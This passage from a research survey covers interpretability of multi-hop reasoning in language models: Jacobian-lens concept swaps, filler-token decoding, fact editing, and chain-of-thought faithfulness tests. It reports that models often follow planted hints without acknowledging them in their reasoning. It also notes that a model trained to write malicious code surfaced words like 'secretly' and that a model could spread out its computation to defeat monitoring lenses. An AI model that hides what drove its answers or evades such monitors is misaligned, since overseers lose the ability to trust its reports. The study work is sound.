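Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of slopes like those Hernandez and colleagues used for single relations. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. In the second line, norm, W and softmax are the model's usual final steps, which turn a vector into token probabilities. If J left every vector unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

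Averaging over unrelated text, rather than over examples of one relation, identifies words that a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. The tuned lens is instead trained to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to show the answer rather than the intermediate step.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never names the animal. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

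Each word has a vector in the lens, which is a direction in the residual stream. To swap two words, the researchers measure how much of each vector the hidden state contains, and exchange the amounts:

c = V⁺ · h
new h = h + V · (swapped c − c)

V contains the vectors for "spider" and "ant". Applying the pseudoinverse V⁺ to the hidden state gives c, a pair of numbers that measure how much of each vector is present. If c is 5 for spider and 1 for ant, the swap makes it 1 for spider and 5 for ant. The part of the hidden state outside these two directions stays the same. The researchers make this swap at every token.

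They repeated the test with 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These swaps might have changed the answer directly, without the model looking up an ant's legs. This could happen if the vector for "spider" also contained some "8" and the vector for "ant" some "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the depths at which the two kinds of swap took effect. If swapping the concepts worked only through a hidden answer, both kinds should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

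### Which part of the representation matters

A model's full representation of a concept contains much more than the concept's lens vector. To find out which part affects the answer, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they could average the hidden states from prompts that implied China without naming it, then subtract the average for all the concepts.

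They split each of these representations into a part that a combination of 25 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop questions:

| What they swapped | Model gave the matching new answer |
| --- | --- |
| The words' own lens vectors | 60% |
| The lens part of the representation | 61% |
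| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

So the small lens part had most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder sometimes worked because later layers can use it to rebuild the concept in a form the lens can read. Clamping the lens part to its value from the normal run prevented this rebuilding and almost eliminated the remainder's effect.

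A broader intervention gave a similar result. It removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token over a range of layers, excluding those for words the model was already about to say. The heaviest version cut accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions or judgements about whether a text was positive or negative. On maths word problems, it did much less damage when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the model no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its hidden states.

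Outside researchers have checked parts of this work. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, applied the lens to a similar prompt about spiders in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens didn't show "spider" until after layer 26. This supports the claim that the lens can detect the concept at earlier layers than the logit lens can. However, the article didn't repeat the swap, and it used Anthropic's code with a lens that another organisation had fitted.

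### A readable concept can be unused

When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

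The same pattern held across eight passages. The model evidently represents the language in more than one way, and the lens detects a different form from the one the model uses to write the next sentence. Similarly, in a two-hop question, "Texas" could appear in the lens even if the model reached the answer through a direct link from Dallas.

A model can use a concept even when the lens doesn't detect it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long the lines were, the lens showed numbers, and swapping them changed the answer. The lens could read the line length only when the model had to report it or calculate with it.

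They suggest that models handle familiar, automatic tasks without this readable form, and need it for tasks that combine information flexibly. That fits their examples, but they can't yet predict which group a new task will fall into. A two-hop question that appeared many times in a model's training data might well be automatic.

### What a failed swap means

On Sonnet 4.5, 30% of the two-hop swaps failed. The model may have used shortcuts for those questions, but a swap can also fail for other reasons, and a larger test gives some idea of what they are.

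Gurnee and colleagues used 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words. For example, they swapped France for China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap, so some of the original swaps failed only because they were too weak.

Most failed swaps involved concepts that had registered only weakly in the lens before the swap. Countries registered most strongly and were the easiest to swap, while number words registered most weakly and swapped poorly. The model may work with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them much as it does countries but the lens vectors for those words are a poor match. The swaps can't distinguish between these explanations.

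A swap may also fail because of the replacement chosen. In Birardi and Paulo's tests, interventions rarely pushed Gemma towards the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. They think this is because the model already gives those capitals a low probability. A swap from Texas to Vermont could therefore work at the intermediate step and still not produce "Montpelier". Strengthening the intervention doesn't always help, since very strong interventions sometimes disrupted the rest of the answer.

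A successful swap shows that the model can use the concept at that point. A failed swap is much less informative, because the researchers may only have changed the wrong thing or changed it by the wrong amount.

### What a list of words leaves out

The Jacobian lens has one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary, so a concept whose name takes several tokens has no single vector. For example, "prompt injection", a type of attack on AI systems, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this limit explains some of the failed swaps, and they have begun extending the method to phrases.

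The lens also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. If it lists "Ben", "teacher" and "doctor", the model might be looking up Ben's doctor or a doctor whom Ben teaches, which are different chains of facts.

Some lists make no sense to human readers, and almost none make sense in roughly the first third of the layers. The early layers may not contain concepts in a form that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may be too crude to translate them across so many layers. This matters for two-hop questions because the first hop may happen early.

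### Reading what happens behind a row of dots

Filler tokens, such as rows of dots, help some models answer multi-hop questions. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tried to recover the intermediate results from the hidden states at the filler positions. They used two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and four kinds of question:

- Add a number to one recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.
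- Add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.
- Give a letter from a name that the model has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state.
- Solve a short chain of equations. If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then da is 81, and 3da − 79 is 164.

They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers. They then subtracted the average over all questions, which removed tokens that always scored highly, and summed what was left to get the top 50 tokens for each question. Finally, they gave this list, without the question or the answer, to another language model acting as a judge and asked it what the first model had been thinking about.

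This table gives the results for DeepSeek V3, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The middle column, which doesn't use the judge, shows how often the intermediate value was among the top two tokens of the relevant type (numbers or words). For two facts, both values had to be in the top two.

| Question | Found without a judge | Found with the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fact plus a number | 84.8% | 94.3% |
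| Two facts added | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| A letter from a recalled name | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Equations | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The judge recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values across both models and all four tasks, counting only questions that the models answered correctly.

The judge may have worked out some of the values instead of reading them. If the list contains "tungsten", a capable judge can supply 74 without seeing it. Brauer and colleagues tested this by replacing the two correct numbers in each list with random ones. The judge's accuracy on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3% to 39.2%, so it relied heavily on the correct numbers. But 39.2% is still high for lists without them, which suggests that the judge sometimes inferred them from other words. The equations are the cleanest case because their made-up variable names give no such clues, and there the judge added almost nothing.

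The method also helped explain wrong answers. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two numerical facts, both numbers usually still appeared at the filler positions, but their sum did not. In these cases, the model had recalled the facts but not combined them.

### Transplanting the dots

To test whether the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues moved them from one run to another. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values at each token and uses them, through attention, to process later tokens. The researchers replaced the keys and values at the filler positions with those from a different question and changed nothing else.

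For example, the original question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the other for Einstein's age at death plus 93 (169). If the model uses what is stored at the dots, the transplant should make 169 more likely. Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots each, the transplant moved the other question's answer from about 96th to 11th in DeepSeek V3's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

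On the equations, the other question's answer rose in rank from about 236th to 15th, and the model gave that answer in 6.4% of 409 pairs. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs, but the new answer was usually wrong for both questions.

The effect also depended on which positions were transplanted. When the model added two facts, the first number was readable at 12 particular positions. Transplanting only those 12 moved the other question's answer up by 65 places, compared with 70 places for the whole filler region. Transplanting the other 41 positions moved it up by only 12 places.

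So the information at the dots does affect the answer, and it is roughly where the lens finds it. But although a value can be read in more than 80% of cases, transplanting it changes the answer in only 13% or fewer. This is probably partly because the original question is still in the prompt, and the model can attend to it directly, which competes with the transplanted information.

Brauer and colleagues also repeated part of their analysis with a Jacobian lens fitted to DeepSeek V3. It located both numbers and their sum at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, with almost the same accuracy. This is evidence from another group that the Jacobian lens can find intermediate values in a different company's model, but it also shows that the simpler logit lens is sometimes good enough.

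### Why a real audit is harder

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew the intermediate step before they looked for it. They could check the list for "spider", choose "ant" as a replacement and predict that the answer would become 6. Someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour may not know which concept to look for, what to replace it with or how the output should change.

The concept may also be harder to name than a state or an atomic number. An intention to deceive, for example, might show up as several loosely related words, or as none. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with definite intermediate values, and they limit their claims to models that aren't trying to hide anything. A model could also learn to spread out its calculations in a way that defeats these methods. Their method requires access to the model's hidden states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models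 such as Claude or GPT.

Some evidence suggests that lenses can find more than facts. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model they knew had been trained to write malicious code, and it showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". They think the lens is useful for monitoring but not sufficient, partly because a harmful habit could become automatic and no longer appear in a readable form. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about attribution graphs. They say that a search that finds nothing wrong is only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed the problem.

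Patel and colleagues searched for intermediate steps without knowing in advance what they would be. They made graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and reviewed the top ten themselves, finding two interesting. In one, Gemma continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with the word "Fork". The graph contained many features related to rivers, although the sentence hadn't mentioned water. When they let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that it had been planning to mention a river, but they didn't report an intervention to test this.

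## Does changing one fact change the conclusions that depend on it?

In a knowledge graph, changing one fact changes the conclusions that depend on it. If Waco replaces Austin in the triple that gives the capital of Texas, the answer to "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" also changes, as it does for every other city in Texas. A language model may store the same fact in several places, so an edit that changes its answer to "What is the capital of Texas?" can leave its answer to the Dallas question unchanged.

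Editing a model's weights tests how it stores facts, because researchers can see which other answers depend on the weights they changed. Swapping Texas for California in a hidden state, by contrast, affects only a single run.

### How a weight edit works

After tracing where GPT-2 XL recalls single facts, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix in an MLP block, W, as a lookup table that turns one vector, the key, into another, the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME changes this matrix in one middle layer:

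1. **Find the key.** Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the neuron activations at the last token. Call the result k.
2. **Find the new value.** Search for an output, v, that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. **Change the weights.** Make the smallest change to W that turns k into v.

The last step has an exact formula, in which C describes the keys that the block receives on ordinary text:

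new W = W + (v − W·k)·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ·k)

For a small example, ignore C and suppose W leaves every pair of numbers unchanged. If k is (1, 0) and v is (3, 2), the new matrix has rows (3, 0) and (2, 1). It turns (1, 0) into (3, 2) and still leaves (0, 1) unchanged. But it turns (0.8, 0.6), which partly overlaps with k, into (2.4, 2.2). Such overlap lets an edit carry over to new wordings, but it can also damage facts about similar subjects.

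MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends ROME to edit many facts at once. It spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT accepts an approximate fit, while ROME requires an exact one.

### Asking about the consequences

Early tests of fact-editing methods checked whether a model gave the edited fact when questioned in several wordings, and whether unrelated facts had stayed the same. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) also tested conclusions that depend on the edited facts. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, kept the chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact, and changed one or more facts in each. ChatGPT wrote three versions of a question about each chain, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly.

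One chain leads from the film character WALL-E to its creator, then to the creator's employer, and then to the employer's headquarters. One edit changes WALL-E's creator from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and another moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow from Glasgow to Beijing. To find the headquarters, the model has to supply the fact that connects the two edits, that Watt worked for the university.

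| Edits the model uses | Chain it follows | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | WALL-E → Andrew Stanton → Pixar | Emeryville |
| Only the new creator | WALL-E → James Watt → University of Glasgow | Glasgow |
| Only the new headquarters | WALL-E → Andrew Stanton → Pixar | Emeryville |
| Both | WALL-E → James Watt → University of Glasgow | Beijing |

Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of the questions that required chaining facts together. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions. With MEMIT, the figures were 96.2% and 7.0%. After ROME edits, the model could recall every fact in the chain for 84.6% of the questions, so missing facts can't explain the drop. Letting the ROME-edited model write out its steps raised its accuracy on the chained questions only to 19.9%.

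Invented facts might be unusually hard for a model to learn, so Zhong and colleagues also tested real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as new heads of government. After these changes were edited in with ROME, GPT-J recalled all of them, but its accuracy on chained questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%.

### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, examined more than chains of facts. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, then Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince. "The profession of Prince's sibling" should have a new possible answer, and so should "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records", since Prince founded it. The edit should also hold when Prince is called "Prince Rogers Nelson". Prince's mother and his existing sister should stay the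 same.

The evaluation included only edits that let the model answer the direct question correctly, and only related facts the model had known beforehand. Edits nearly always still worked when a question used another name for the subject. But GPT-2 XL, edited with ROME, passed only about 38% of the tests that combined the new fact with another, and 27% of those that required a logical consequence of the new fact. It also correctly answered only 38% of the questions whose answers should have stayed the same.

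In a sample of 200 failures from LLaMA, an early Meta model, ROME had left the original answer in place in only 20.5%. In the rest, the model's output was something like "unknown", or a wrong or irrelevant answer. The edits had reached related facts, but had often disrupted them instead of updating them.

### Why edits miss the second hop

When an edit to one fact doesn't change the conclusions that depend on it, one explanation is that the edit is in the wrong layers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, suppressed the bridge entity in GPT-J's state at the last token of two-hop questions. Their results suggest that the model looks up the second fact in MLP layers 17 to 21. The editing method MEMIT changes earlier layers of GPT-J, 3 to 8, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability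 Promotion* (2024).

Suppose an edit makes Hartford the capital of Spain. "The mayor of the capital of Spain" mentions Spain directly, so the edited early layers can retrieve Hartford. For "the capital of the country where Barcelona is", the model must first identify Spain. By then it may be past the edited layers, so it may still retrieve Madrid. PMET, an editor similar to MEMIT, scored 64.3% on two-hop questions when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second.

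He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this more directly by applying ROME at different depths in GPT-J. These are the accuracies on two-hop questions:

| Layers edited | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
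| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

The pattern fits the explanation, but 10% is very low, so depth can't be the only problem. Late edits also often fail when the question is reworded. After an edit at layer 20, GPT-J gave the new answer to a rephrased version of the direct question less than a third of the time. The key for a subject varies more between wordings in later layers, so the lookup often fails to retrieve the new value.

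Copying the edit into six layers helped a lot with second hops, but it also damaged many facts about similar subjects. On a separate test, the share of those facts left intact fell from 76% with one edited layer to 17% with six.

In 46% of cases, the original answer was also still among the edited model's ten most likely tokens. He et al. suggest that ROME adds a stronger competing signal without erasing the old one. That signal can be so strong that the model outputs the new bridge entity instead of the final answer. After an edit at layer 5, the model gave 85 correct two-hop answers when the edited fact was the first hop, but 121 when the researchers excluded the new bridge entity from its possible outputs.

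A much simpler memory has the same problem. *TANSAR* (2026) stores about 3,000 artificial facts as associations in a matrix, and each of its 450 edits adds a new fact and a rule that retracts the old one. Without the retraction rules, contradictory answers rose from 0.5% to 25.1%. A database would also give contradictory answers if someone added a new fact without deleting the old one.

### Training the model to use the new fact

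Several newer methods try to make the edited fact available wherever a chain will need it. Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, makes a further edit in deeper layers, using a two-hop prompt. On MQuAKE questions where the edited fact came late in the chain, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6.5% with PMET to 33.4%.

*CaKE* (circuit-aware knowledge editing; Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model on small exercises that require the new fact. Suppose an edit changes the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. One exercise might say that Mathews is wearing green and ask for the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to identify Mathews before it can use the fact, which pushes the fact into later layers. Another might say that a book covers the United Kingdom on page 6 and China on page 72, and ask which page covers Mathews's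 country. The model then has to recall his new citizenship before it can find the page.

When asked for the capital of Mathews's country, the model edited with CaKE answered "London", while the one edited with MEMIT answered "Moscow". On a larger set of MQuAKE questions, CaKE scored 57.3% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 27.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, 17.6% for ROME and 11.5% for MEMIT.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, instead trace which parts of the network contribute to a multi-hop answer, and train only those parts on the new fact. Their method scored 49.0% on GPT-2 XL and 59.3% on GPT-J, against 40.5% and 56.3% for CaKE. But they find those parts using a prompt that already chains the relevant facts together, and someone updating a model can't list every chain in which a fact will appear.

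Scores from different papers are hard to compare. ROME on GPT-J gets 7.4% in Zhong and colleagues' tests and 23.2% in Zhao and colleagues'.

### Saying a fact and using it

MQuAKE scores also mix two kinds of question. If the edited fact comes last, the answer is the very word that the edit taught the model to say. If it comes earlier, the model has to use that word's meaning to find something else. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separated the two. Ordinary fine-tuning already got 81–89% of the two-hop questions right when the edited fact came last. These are the results on 213 questions where an unedited fact followed an edited one:

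| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original facts, before editing | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

CaKE was no better than ordinary fine-tuning here, so its higher overall scores don't show that it solved the problem it was designed for.

LEGIBLE is Shi's own method. It fine-tunes the model on the new fact and adds a penalty on the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Eddie Mathews":

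penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

h is that hidden state, and e is the unedited model's state at "United Kingdom" in "This is about the United Kingdom". Training therefore gives later layers a state for the description that resembles the state for the country itself. A second penalty discourages changes to the states for a few other people. LEGIBLE uses no multi-hop questions in training, and it worked as well on the 75% of test questions whose phrase for the bridge entity had not appeared in training as it did on the rest.

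Different editing methods can therefore fail at opposite ends of a chain. Fine-tuning does well when the new fact comes last but badly when it comes earlier. AlphaEdit, which changes early MLP layers much as MEMIT does, scored 46–53% on the questions in the table but only 2–12% when the model had to work out the subject of the edited fact.

None of these methods updates a model nearly as cleanly as a knowledge graph can be updated. Shi checked facts with the same relation but a different subject, such as other people's citizenship. Of the facts Llama 3 8B had known before the edit, it still got only 25% right after a CaKE edit and 46% after a LEGIBLE edit, compared with over 90% after an AlphaEdit edit. Yao and colleagues had found that CaKE barely changed the same model's scores on general benchmarks, so those benchmarks evidently don't detect this kind of damage.

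### Leaving the weights alone

A simpler option is to put the new fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues did this with a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On LLaMA, this scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than ROME across their ripple tests. But GPT-3 often produced an "I don't know" answer when a question required a logical consequence of the new fact.

With thousands of edits, the model needs a way to find the relevant one. Zhong and colleagues built MeLLo, which keeps the edits in an external store. The model splits a question into steps. For each step, it gives a provisional answer, retrieves the most similar edit, and changes the answer if the two conflict.

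With one question's edits in the store, GPT-J scored 38.9%, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT with written reasoning. GPT-J's score was 14.2% when the store held the edits for 3,000 questions. On the real-world updates, GPT-3.5 scored 91.1% with one question's edits and 85.5% with the edits for all 1,868 questions. The method depends on the model following its format, though. Yao and colleagues got only 16.1% with Llama 3 8B, which often didn't follow the format.

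An external store of facts helps keep answers up to date because people can read, correct and delete its entries. But it reveals little about how the model represents facts, because the old facts are still in the weights and the model writes out the steps that link one fact to the next.

### What a failed ripple shows

Suppose an edited model gives the United Kingdom as Mathews's country of citizenship, but still gives "Washington, D.C." as the capital of his country. In a knowledge graph, both answers would depend on the single record that the edit replaced, but that can't be true here. The model may have a second copy of the fact, it may have memorised a link from Mathews to Washington, or the edit may have written the new fact in a form that the next hop can't use.

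Shi tested the last possibility by taking models edited with other fine-tuning methods and replacing only the bridge entity's hidden state with the new entity's. On Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So in many of these failures, the model could still do the second hop, and the problem was the edit.

A conclusion that does change after an edit is more informative, provided the editing method didn't also train the model on chains of facts. Yao and colleagues picked questions that Llama 3 8B could answer even without the first relation, such as naming the capital for the Eiffel Tower with no mention of a country, which the usual test would classify as shortcuts. When they used AlphaEdit to change the first fact, the model gave the new final answer in about 65% of cases. If the model had relied on a memorised link between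 the first entity and the final answer, it would have kept giving the old answer, so it was probably using the bridge entity in most of these cases. The remaining cases could be real shortcuts or failed edits.

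## Do written reasoning steps match the inference, and can each be verified?

A written chain of thought can be unfaithful, invalid or both. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas and adds that a geography professor believes the answer is Austin. A model might choose Austin because of the professor, then write, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the answer is Austin." This reasoning is valid but unfaithful, because it leaves out the professor's opinion, which determined the answer.

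Another model might write: "Dallas is in Texas, and Houston is the largest city in Texas, so the capital is Houston." If the model reached Houston that way, the explanation is faithful, but its last step is invalid because the conclusion doesn't follow from the two facts, even though both are true. A logic check would pass the professor chain and fail the Houston chain, while a perfect faithfulness test would do the opposite.

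### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to plant something that influences the answer and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes an early version by Turpin and colleagues, who found that cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Young's own test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
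2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young took the hint types from Chen and colleagues (2025), who used questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. By Young's account, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints in only 25% of the cases where they had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

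Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Text hints produced 10,276 switches to the wrong option. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, according to two methods of judging the same texts.

| What the hint claims | Switches | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by word patterns and a panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
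| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about hints that give a professor's opinion. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, explains that word patterns detect a mention of the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the model had relied on it. A model might write that a professor favours option B, then justify B on unrelated grounds. In 883 of the professor cases, the word patterns and panel counted the explanation as faithful but Sonnet did not. The reverse happened in two cases.

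The question given to Sonnet is closer to what faithfulness means, but the result is still one language model's judgment of another's text. The ranking of the models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of 12 by one method and seventh by the other.

In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Sonnet as the judge, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, and the criteria for counting a hint as acknowledged were probably broader, so the higher score doesn't show that the model became more honest.

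Many users see a model's final answer but not its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words associated with a hint given to the model. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. The search was crude, however, since its words included "consistent", which could appear in almost any argument.

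A hint test shows only whether a model reports the influence that researchers planted. A model could acknowledge the professor's hint and still write steps it never used. An ordinary question about Dallas contains no hint, so researchers have to check instead whether the written word "Texas" affected the answer.

### Changing a written step

A researcher can test whether a written step affects the answer by editing it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the researcher changes its written step "Dallas is in Texas" to "Dallas is in California" before letting it continue. If the model now answers "Sacramento", the written step affected the answer. If it still answers "Austin", it may have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or it may have recognised the mistake and ignored it.

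Lanham and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind on Claude models. According to Young, they cut the models' written reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

Cutting text from the written reasoning is a poor test of whether its content matters, because it also gives the model fewer tokens to compute with. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that many experiments on reasoning mix these two effects. A better test keeps the amount of text about the same and changes a step so that a different answer becomes correct.

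In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 open models on four tasks where a fixed rule turns the written steps into an answer. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, the model marks six to eight statements as true or false and adds up the points for the true ones. The researchers first checked whether the model's grade matched its own list, then changed the list and asked for the grade again. If they changed a 2-point statement from true to false, the grade should fall by 2.

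When the model's original steps were right, they introduced an error, and when the steps were wrong, they corrected them. These are the results, with the 12-model averages calculated from the paper's figures for each model:

| Task | Written steps | Answer matches the original steps, average | Also matches after the edit, average | Same two figures for Qwen3 235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
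| Grade a chemistry answer | True-or-false list | 63% | 46% | 83%, 70% |
| Check a factual claim | Answers to smaller questions | 70% | 46% | 45%, 10% |
| Check a statement against a table | A database query | 29% | 22% | 66%, 56% |
| Predict a program's output | Values of its variables at each step | 46% | 23% | 74%, 16% |

Agreement between a model's answer and its written steps doesn't show that the steps determined the answer. The drop for Qwen3 235B on programs is especially large, probably because the code was still in the prompt and a capable model can work out the output from the code without using the written values.

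A model that ignores an error inserted into its steps and gives the program's real output is arguably doing the right thing. But Somov and colleagues found that models generally followed inserted errors more often than corrections, so a doctor who corrects one item on a model's diagnostic checklist can't assume that the diagnosis will change to match.

When the model passed its steps to an external program that applied the rule, the gap nearly closed, shrinking to less than 3 percentage points in most cases. Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that models had often failed because they had difficulty applying the rule. But the external program also stops the model from answering directly from the original question, so the result doesn't show whether the earlier failures came from difficulty applying the rule or from answering directly. Somov and colleagues favour the second explanation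 for the task of predicting a program's output.

The most strongly worded instruction to trust the edited steps raised Qwen3 8B's score for matching both times from 52% to 63% on chemistry but lowered it from 31% to 21% on factual claims. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the chemistry score to 73%. On factual claims, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the score at 29%, so the model had become much better at the task without relying more on its written steps.

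### Models trained to reason in hidden vectors

Some models learn to replace written steps with hidden vectors, which leaves no text to edit. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) studies two methods of training them. COCONUT starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with hidden states, each of which becomes the model's next input. CODI uses six hidden states from the start and trains the model to imitate itself answering with written steps.

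One study changed the facts in the question instead of the reasoning. Each question described a network of links in ordinary sentences and asked which of two things could be reached from a starting point. For 405 questions, the researchers edited the links slightly so that the other option became correct, and confirmed the new answer with a search program. They then measured responsiveness, the share of originally correct answers that changed to the new correct answer.

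In a GPT-2 model trained with COCONUT, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% between training epochs 11 and 20, while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. An epoch is one pass through the training data. For each method, they also tested the version that did best on separate validation questions:

| How the model reasons | Responsiveness |
| --- | --- |
| Writes out its steps | 72.5% |
| COCONUT | 16.6% |
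| CODI | 3.8% |
| Answers at once | 0.3% |

Late in training, the COCONUT model answered 96.8% of questions correctly after edits that left the right answer unchanged, so the edits alone didn't confuse it. After edits that changed the right answer, it answered only 20.9% correctly. It had probably learned some regularity in the questions that usually led to the right answer without following the links.

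The hidden states also came to affect the answers less. Late in training, Jin and colleagues could replace all of them with random noise and the GPT-2 models' answers rarely changed. But this isn't true of hidden reasoning in general. When they trained COCONUT models on maths problems, the answers became less sensitive to noise if the model chose between two options, and more sensitive if it had to produce the number itself.

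Tracking the model during training also suggested a partial remedy. Responsiveness fell most when training replaced the last written step in a chain, and delaying that replacement by six epochs delayed the fall. Jin and colleagues then trained each hidden state to predict the first token of the entity that the missing step would have reached, which is the bridge entity for every step except the last. In a shortened version of the training, this raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30%, still far below that of the model that wrote out its steps. They tested this only on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights.

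### Matching steps against a knowledge graph

Validity is easier to check, because it doesn't depend on what happened inside the model. One approach is to look for the model's chain in a knowledge graph. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of finding Justin Bieber's brother:

- (Justin Bieber, child of, Jeremy Bieber)
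- (Jeremy Bieber, father of, Jaxon Bieber)

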